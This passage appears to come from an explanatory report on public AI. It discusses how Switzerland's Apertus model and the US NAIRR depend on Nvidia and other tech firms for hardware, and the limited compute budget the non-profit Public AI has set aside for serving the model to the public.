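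Public AI also depends on the companies it is meant to counterbalance. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia engineers helped train Apertus. NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). Schneier and his co-author warn that technology companies use the phrase "sovereign AI" to sell systems that governments pay for but may not control. Buying chips is safer than renting them, because Nvidia cannot easily take back a chip it has sold, whereas a company that donates cloud time can stop at any moment. But when the chips wear out, the owner must still buy replacements from Nvidia or one of its few competitors.

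Access for the general public is even more fragile. The Apertus team built no consumer app, so a non-profit called Public AI offers the model through a website. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced that the non-profit had set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours on 20 clusters, enough to keep 13 GPUs running for a year. A public option that millions of people used every day would need a permanent budget for running the model as well as training it.
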